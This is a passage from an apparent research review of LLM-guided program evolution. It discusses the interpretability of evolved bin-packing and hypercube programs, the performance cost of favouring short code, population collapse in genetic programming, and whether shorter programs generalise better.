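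DataDIVER's two stages are a better comparison because they use the same search system, language model and data. Complexity rose during the first stage and fell during the second. But three things changed at once in the second stage: it selected on Halstead measures, its prompts included instructions to simplify the code, and another model rewrote the results. The new names and comments from the rewrite don't affect Halstead effort, so the drop in effort probably comes from the search. But they could easily explain part of the difference in readability, because the best-fitting programs weren't rewritten in the same way.

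### Bin-packing rules that people could read but not explain

Herrmann and Pallez reached a much less favourable verdict on bin packing. Besides the FunSearch functions, they studied one from EoH, evolved for bins of 100 units. It has eight short statements, each with a named result and a comment. If b is the free space in a bin, s is the item's size and g = b − s is the gap left afterwards, the function comes down to:

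value = b / (eᵍ(eᵍ + 0.7)) + s√g / b

Bins with more than four times as much room as the item needs get an extra 0.5. The comment on that line says this penalises large bins, but it favours them, because the item goes into the bin with the highest value.

Anyone with a calculator can follow these steps. The behaviour is harder to see. Here are the values for an item of size 40:

| Gap left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 (empty bin) |
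|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 23.5 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.16 | 3.10 |

The program puts the item in a bin where it would leave at most one unit free. If no such bin exists, it chooses a partly filled bin where the item would leave at least 27 units free, and otherwise an empty bin. The number 27 does not appear in the code, and the threshold depends on the item's size. For an item of size 30, it is 13.

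This is a variant of the rule in the eleven-case function, which is to fill a bin almost completely or leave plenty of room. Herrmann and Pallez found the same principle behind the four-statement FunSearch function, but only by running experiments that they say they would also have needed for a black box.

They ask whether someone who looked at the code could have predicted that it would beat best fit. They answer no for both the EoH function and the four-statement one. Best fit itself might not meet this demanding standard, since a reader can't tell from its one line how few bins it will use, and theorists needed proofs to establish how well it does on random items. But the question separates being able to follow a rule from being able to explain why it succeeds.

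Once they had the principle, Herrmann and Pallez could write it down with two thresholds, a and b:

1. If the item would leave less than about a units in some bin, use the tightest such bin.
2. Otherwise, use a bin where it would leave more than about b units.
3. Otherwise, open a new bin.

On the instances with items from 20 to 100, the simple rule with a = 5 and b = 24 beat the eleven-case function by 0.71% on average. On the other set, the rule with a = 1 and b = 21 beat the four-statement function by 0.12% and EoH's by 0.15%. The margins are small, and Herrmann and Pallez picked the best thresholds for each set. Still, the simple rule did no worse than the functions it was compared with, and all their experiments, including the tuning, ran in a few minutes on a laptop.

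This result can support either side. The searches never found the simple rule, and the people who did relied heavily on experiments. But they found it by studying evolved programs, and they concede that it may have helped to know that something better than best fit existed. They also seem to have become more doubtful that the heuristics are interpretable. *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025), a set of slides from July, concludes that they are, but adds "not that easily ?" in brackets. The later paper calls them largely opaque even to experts.

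The explanation also implies that these heuristics will do badly when there are many small items or few items overall. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested five LLM-evolved bin-packing heuristics on a wide range of datasets, and according to Herrmann and Pallez, many did poorly outside a narrow set of instances. Someone with the explanation could have predicted much of this without running the tests.

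### Decompiling a hypercube

In one mathematical case, readers were able to derive an explanation from a program. The problem concerns a network in which each point is a possible order of n cards, and two points are joined if swapping two cards turns one order into the other. Mathematicians wanted to know the dimension of the largest hypercube in this network, where a square has dimension 2, a cube has dimension 3, and so on.

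Pairing up the cards is an easy way to find a hypercube in the network of orders. With four cards, swapping the first two and swapping the last two are independent choices, so they produce four orders that form a square. In general, pairing n cards gives a hypercube of dimension n/2. This is not the best method, because the network for four cards also contains a hypercube of dimension 4, which uses 16 of the 24 orders.

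*AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) describes how Williamson, Jordan Ellenberg and three other mathematicians scored programs by the average size of the hypercubes they built for n from 10 to 50. FunSearch found larger hypercubes than the group expected. AlphaEvolve then ran overnight and produced a program that did much better still and seemed to work for every n.

*Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026) presents a construction that mathematicians derived from a program found by AlphaEvolve. They had the complete code but didn't understand why it worked, so they spent several days "decompiling" it, as Williamson puts it, into a form that made sense to people. The construction gives a hypercube whose dimension grows like n log n, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

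Other mathematicians can now use the idea without seeing the program. *Hypercube Richardson varieties from magic words* (2026) gives a new proof that these objects are hypercubes and studies the geometric shapes that go with them. Herrmann and Pallez looked for similar follow-up work on the evolved bin-packing rules. As of October 2025, they had found none among the 91 papers that cite FunSearch and mention bin packing.

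The case also supports Ellenberg's remark about learning from evolved programs, though Ellenberg was again part of the team. The group's scoring method probably helped, because a program that must work for every n from 10 to 50 can't easily memorise each answer and so is likely to contain a general pattern. Williamson doesn't give the program's length, so it's impossible to say whether a shorter one would have saved any of those days.

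### What short code helps with

Short code helps readers most with following a program's steps. DataDIVER's programs became easier to read at each lower floor, which agrees with the experiments in which people spent longer on more complex code.

Short code helps less reliably with predicting behaviour. DataDIVER's simpler programs were good for this because each mechanism sits in its own few lines, so a reader can consider habit separately from reward. But the four-statement bin-packing function is much harder to predict than the longer eleven-case one, and EoH's function combines everything into one sum, which hides the threshold. Readers need to see the numbers that decide the outcome, and a length penalty can just as easily push a search toward formulas that hide them.

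Much of the explanation for why a program succeeds lies outside its code, even when the code is short. The bin-packing function, for example, contains no sign that the smallest item has size 20, and explaining the hypercube result required a proof. Brevity still helps indirectly because a short program has fewer parts to delete and test, which is how researchers found the overwriting rule in the human data.

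### Who has tested readers

Most claims that evolved programs are interpretable come from the people who evolved them. The ratings of DataDIVER's programs are the impressions of its own team, which includes neuroscientists who know this kind of model well. In *Data-Driven Discovery of Interpretable Kalman Filter Variants through Large Language Models*, Saketos, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2025) evolved new versions of the Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a moving object's state from noisy measurements. They call the results interpretable, but the contributions they list are about discovery and performance, and none concerns readers. Herrmann and Pallez had no part in the searches they examined, but they are only two readers and looked at one problem.

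Researchers have tested ordinary participants on other kinds of programs. In *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, people compared pairs of programs for solving mazes. They reliably chose the shorter program when asked which was better. When asked which would solve more mazes, they chose the more general program more often than chance, so they could predict something about behaviour from the code. Only the second question tests understanding, because people can like short code without understanding it.

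*Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020) showed people explanations taken from machine-learned logic programs. It proposes a "cognitive window", meaning that a learned program can work as an explanation only if people could plausibly learn it themselves and can apply it without overloading their working memory. The second condition favors short programs, but a program that meets it may still be one that people couldn't plausibly learn.

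DataDIVER's output could be used for a proper test of legibility, because it includes programs for the same task at four levels of complexity. Outside researchers could each read one program and predict the next choice in 50 new sequences. Their accuracy and time would show how much each reduction in Halstead effort improves legibility. No published study of evolved programs seems to have run such a test.

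## What simplicity costs in performance

Favouring short programs can lower the scores a search achieves, but few published figures isolate the effect. Some studies removed this preference together with other features, and others compared systems that have little in common.

### A fair comparison

The basic experiment is to run the same search many times with parsimony pressure and many times without it. Both versions need the same language model, seed program and evaluator, and their prompts should differ only in any request for short code.

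The choice of model or prompt can outweigh the effect of pressure toward simplicity. In *Let the Barbarians In*, GPT-5's programs averaged 461 lines and Gemini 3.0's averaged 289, with no length control. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ShinkaEvolve matched its published circle-packing result in all three runs when the prompt contained expert hints, but in only one of three when it didn't.

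The two versions also need equal budgets, measured in either attempts or money. If short programs halve the tokens per attempt, the same money buys twice as many attempts. Comparing at equal attempts shows how the pressure affects the search, while comparing at equal spending shows what the user gets, so both are worth reporting.

Comparing search strategies at one budget isn't enough. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, compared three strategies on five common tasks while varying the number of separate runs and the length of each run. The ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

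Small losses in performance are hard to detect with few runs. LLM-Meta-SR used three runs of each version to compare program lengths. If final scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.016, too large to reliably detect a real loss of 0.01. Thirty runs of each version would reduce the standard error to about 0.005.

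Average scores can also exaggerate how much parsimony pressure hurts performance. *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure* (1998) found that the poor average results of parsimony pressure in genetic programming came from "failed" populations, which overshadowed the ones where the pressure worked. Suppose every run scores 0.90 without the pressure. With it, eight runs in ten score 0.90 and two get stuck at 0.20, for an average of 0.76. The pressure seems to lower scores by 0.14, but someone who runs the search twice and keeps the better program has a 96% chance of still getting 0.90. Listing every run's final score would show this.

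For each run, the experiment should record the search score, the held-out score, the program's length and running time, and the tokens spent. It would also benefit from a third version in which the search ignores length and someone simplifies the winning program afterwards. If that version produces equally short programs with equal scores, there is little reason to steer the search itself toward short code. No published study seems to have run this whole design.

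### Unused code as raw material

Chen and colleagues left redundant statements in their programs during the search that found the Lion optimizer, because deleting an unused line can remove the first half of a later improvement. This loss is serious when edits are random. If a random edit has a one in 1,000 chance of writing each half, it has roughly a one in a million chance of writing both together.

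A language model can write both halves at once, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that it often restores deleted code. The most direct test with a language model also favours deletion, since DiSciPLE became more accurate when software removed unused code and weak features from every new program. But this result doesn't show the effect of removing unused code alone.

Programs that break a rule can still contain useful code, so *Let the Barbarians In* recommends giving them a low score instead of zero, which keeps that code available for later attempts. The same reasoning favours a length penalty over a hard length limit.

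### Collapse onto trivial programs

When a search selects on both score and size, a program of the smallest possible size is very hard to remove, because no other program can be smaller. In genetic programming, such programs sometimes fill the whole population.

Badran and Rockett (2010), in *The Influence of Mutation on Population Dynamics in Multiobjective Genetic Programming*, studied when this happens. In one set of experiments, they evolved a population of 100 trees to work out whether an even or odd number of six inputs were on, selecting for few errors and few nodes. When crossover was the only kind of edit, the population collapsed to single-node trees in every one of many tens of runs. In one setup, this took about ten generations.

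The population collapses because crossover sometimes replaces an entire tree with a single node from another tree. The resulting tree is so small that it ranks highly and often becomes a parent. Two single-node parents can only produce more single-node trees, so eventually crossover can no longer build larger ones. When Badran and Rockett followed every crossover with a mutation that inserted a new random branch, the collapse didn't happen.

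Small programs can still crowd out better ones when the search uses mutation. In *Evolvability Degeneration in Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, Liu, Virgolin and colleagues (2022) evolved 500 formulas using non-dominated sorting, the selection method in EvoMO-SR. Single-node formulas always made up more than 30% of the population, and formulas with more than 20 nodes hardly ever appeared. Duplicates are part of the problem because a copy ties with the original on both objectives, so neither dominates the other and both survive.

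Liu and colleagues then collected good formulas of many sizes and measured how often each size produced accurate offspring. Larger formulas produced them more often, so the small ones were taking up space without leading to improvements. Their fix estimates this success rate for each size during the search and uses it to limit how many formulas of that size survive. On ten datasets, it did at least as well as seven existing methods in almost all comparisons.

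A language model is unlikely to cut a working program down to one variable by accident, so crossover mostly stops being a cause of the problem, but selection still is one. EvoMO-SR keeps only ten formulas, so three copies of a trivial one would take up nearly a third of the places. A language model may also supply less variety than random mutation, as Gurkan and colleagues found with one small model.

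No published work on LLM-guided search seems to report a collapse. Discarding duplicates and requiring a minimum score, as in DataDIVER's second search, should each make a collapse less likely.

### Problems with many cases

Some good programs are long because their problem has many cases. A GPU kernel, a program that runs on a graphics chip, may need different code for small matrices, large ones, and ones that don't divide evenly into blocks. A contest heuristic may need a different strategy for each range of input sizes.

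A length penalty works badly for programs that gain speed from many special cases. Suppose a kernel handles ten matrix shapes equally often, and 30 lines of special code make any one shape 20% faster. Each special case then adds 2 points to the average speed-up. If the penalty is 0.1 points per line, each case loses 3 points, so the search rejects all ten and gives up a 20% speed-up. At 0.05 points per line, each case loses only 1.5 points, so the search keeps all ten and adds 300 lines. Because every case has the same gain and the same length, no penalty rate would make the search stop at three or four.

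A Pareto front would keep every version, from no special cases to ten, and the user could choose among them. Weighting the shapes by how often they occur in practice would also help. If one shape accounts for 60% of the work, its special case is worth 12 points and would be kept under either penalty, while special cases for rare shapes may not add enough to justify their extra lines.

Total length also exaggerates how hard these programs are to read. Readers spend less effort on each repetition of a familiar block, and someone interested in only one shape can skip the code for the others. Limiting the length of each case would probably improve readability more than limiting the length of the whole file.

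### What short programs save

Prompts contain earlier programs, so shorter programs leave the model fewer tokens to process. At ten tokens per line, two 300-line programs add 6,000 tokens to every prompt, while two 60-line programs add 1,200. The model may also make better use of a short prompt. Lin and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models use long contexts unevenly.

Asking for simplicity can itself use more tokens. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reverse Engineering*, built DIO-Agent, a search that works out a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. It tells the model to try the simplest kind of edit first. The search used 3,738 tokens per iteration with this instruction and 3,369 without it.

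Short programs can take less compute to evaluate, but a three-line loop can run for hours, so penalizing compute use is a more direct way to reduce it. When Lin and colleagues penalized their document-ranking programs for token use at run time, ranking quality on held-out queries fell on ten of the twelve datasets. This is a clear loss in performance from limiting token use, but it is little evidence about the effect of favoring short programs.

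Shorter programs also have fewer places for mistakes. If each line had an independent 0.2% chance of containing a bug, a 50-line program would have about a 10% chance of at least one, and a 300-line program about 45%. The evaluator catches many bugs, but not those that affect only untested inputs.

### Whether shorter programs generalise better

People often expect short programs to do better on new data because such programs have less room to fit the quirks of the test instances. They usually justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

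In machine learning, Occam's razor can mean that simple models are worth having because people can understand them, which is hard to dispute. It can also mean that simple models are more accurate on new data, which isn't true as a general rule.

The standard argument for the second claim is that a short program that passes its tests is less likely to have passed by luck, because there are far fewer short programs than long ones. A useless program that gets each yes-or-no test case right half the time has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 cases. The chance that at least one such program passes is about one in 100,000 if a search tries ten of them, and about 61% if it tries a million.

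Trying few programs protects against overfitting, whatever their length. Ten enormous programs chosen before anyone looked at the data would be as safe as ten short ones. Simplicity improves accuracy only on problems that tend to have simple answers.

Experimental results are mixed. In *Occam's Razor Just Got Sharper*, Esmeir and Markovitch sampled decision trees that fit the same training data in many real-world domains, and found support for preferring the smaller ones. Because all the trees fit their training data, this is evidence for breaking ties by length, but it doesn't show that giving up some fit for a smaller tree would help.

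In genetic programming, bloat and overfitting are separate problems. *Measuring Bloat, Overfitting and Functional Complexity in Genetic Programming* reports that eliminating bloat doesn't necessarily eliminate overfitting, and vice versa. *Model Selection and Overfitting in Genetic Programming* (2015) cites earlier work in which programs overfitted without bloating.

For example, the eleven-case bin-packing function described earlier is bloated, but its five idle cases don't make it any worse on new items of the same sizes. The functions that Weindel and Heckel's search hard-coded for one length of bit string could be short and still crash on every other length.

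Measuring a formula's behavior instead of its length hasn't solved the problem of overfitting either. *An empirical study of functional complexity as an indicator of overfitting* (2011) tested two measures of how much a formula's output bends or jumps. Both were generally poor indicators of overfitting, though one might work in extreme cases.

#### Evidence from language models

DIO-Agent provides the best evidence that simplicity can help. In one of its examples, the task is to find the rule behind f(4) = [2, 2], f(6) = [2, 3], f(30) = [2, 3, 5] and a few more pairs. A program that stores all the answers in a list passes every visible example but fails on f(9), while a program that divides by 2, 3 and so on in a loop finds the prime factors of any number.

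The system steers away from the list in two ways. Its prompt ranks edits from constants to variables, then `if` statements, then loops, and its selection score is:

accuracy − 0.1 × complexity − 0.1 × memorisation

The last term measures things like how much of the code is copied from the examples. A preference for simplicity improved the result in this case, since the share of tasks solved on held-out tests fell from 58.6% to 53.8% without the ranked edits.

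Program length was also associated with failure. Of the 42 runs that failed the held-out tests, 36 had passed every visible example. The failed programs averaged 834 characters and the successful ones 250. Harder tasks probably explain part of this gap, because they need longer programs and runs on them fail more often. Dong and colleagues did adjust for difficulty in analyzing how programs changed over a run. Steady simplification was still associated with success, with a raw success rate of 94%, while programs that only grew did worst.

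*Evolutionary Search for Automated Design of Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Seleznyov, Korbut and colleagues, 2026) evolved programs that use signals from inside a small language model to estimate whether a factual claim it reads is wrong. The prompt included the instruction "Use up to 3 features." GPT-OSS-120B's programs stayed within that limit, but the Claude models' programs used 10 to 30. The Claude programs generalised better across nine datasets, though the search had used only one of them, and the best program was a weighted sum of 36 features.

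This compares different models as well as different lengths. Within each model's own runs, longer programs scored consistently higher on held-out data only for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other four models, including the newer Opus 4.6, showed no consistent relationship. The advantage also disappeared on a second task, deciding which of a model's answers to trust, where the 36-feature program scored 54.3 and the simple formula that most of the searches started from scored 54.4.

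The two results are consistent if the best program length depends on the problem. Prime factorisation has a short, exact solution, so extra code usually just handles specific examples that the program can't solve with a general method. Whether a claim is false may depend on many weak signals, so extra code to check each one can add a little accuracy.

More varied tests address overfitting directly. One task in *Let the Barbarians In* involves scheduling jobs on cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable at any time. Programs evolved on a single pattern of availability did worse on unseen workloads, and using varied patterns reduced the problem. Some EvoTrace contest programs did worse on private tests without getting longer, so a length limit would not have prevented this.

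### Simple searches against elaborate ones

The search can also be simpler. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* tested two basic methods, neither of which chooses parent programs by score. The first samples many independent programs from a model and keeps the best. The second generates a batch, then prompts the model with a random selection of the programs that ran to get another batch.

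| Task | Elaborate system | Independent samples did at least as well | Batches did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 problems | 6 of 9 |
| Contest heuristics | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The methods had the same budget within each task, such as $20 per mathematical problem. In a fourth test, the systems designed procedures for answering competition maths questions with a small model. At first, every procedure they found did worse than majority voting, which means asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had picked procedures that scored well by chance on a small, noisy evaluation. With more careful evaluation, independent sampling found one that did about as well as majority voting.

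The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and Oved and colleagues found that rankings can change with the budget. On one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve built a set of 593 points, while both basic methods reached only 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge.

These methods are simple to run, but their programs aren't necessarily short, and the paper doesn't compare program lengths. Still, an independent sample has no ancestors, so it can't inherit their leftover code. On one task that Oved and colleagues tested, more runs with fewer iterations than usual would have scored better. Fewer edits per program should also mean less clutter.

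An easy method to try before adding any parsimony pressure is to generate several hundred independent programs, keep those whose scores are within a small tolerance of the best, and take the shortest. Any search method said to produce short code with a good score should be able to beat this baseline.

### Where anyone has measured a cost

These are the closest things to direct tests. Most of them come from a few runs with models that are now old.

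| Task | What favoured simple or cheap programs | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rules for symbolic regression | Line limit and selection on length | No loss in five comparisons |
| Oscillator formulas | Selection on node count | More error inside the training range, usually less outside it |
| Models of human and animal choices | Second search for simplicity, with a minimum fit | Up to half of the gain over handcrafted models, depending on the minimum |
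| Programs inferred from examples | Simplest edits first | 4.8 percentage points more tasks solved |
| Predictions from satellite images | Removing unused code and weak features | About 9% less error |
| Symmetric sets of vectors | Skeleton | Full set in 2 of 5 runs, against 0 of 5 without it |
| Document ranking | Charge for tokens used | Quality fell from 0.346 to 0.305 |

Favoring simpler code reduces performance most clearly when the program has to fit data closely, because each extra term can remove a little more error. No loss appeared where the search mostly had unnecessary code to remove.

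No published curve of score against code length seems to exist for GPU kernels, contest heuristics or machine-learning research agents. These are also the areas where programs are longest and where many special cases may be necessary. Correlations from ordinary runs, like those that van Stein and colleagues reported, can't replace such a curve because they don't isolate the effect of length.

Contest heuristics would be a good place to start testing how a length limit affects performance. Fifty programs per problem were enough to compare search methods, and AtCoder's private tests provide a held-out score. Bin packing would take even less compute. *Beyond the Hype* assembled 6,064 instances from 12 datasets to compare evolved rules with hand-designed ones, and the same instances could be used to test whether rules evolved under a length limit generalize better than rules evolved without one.
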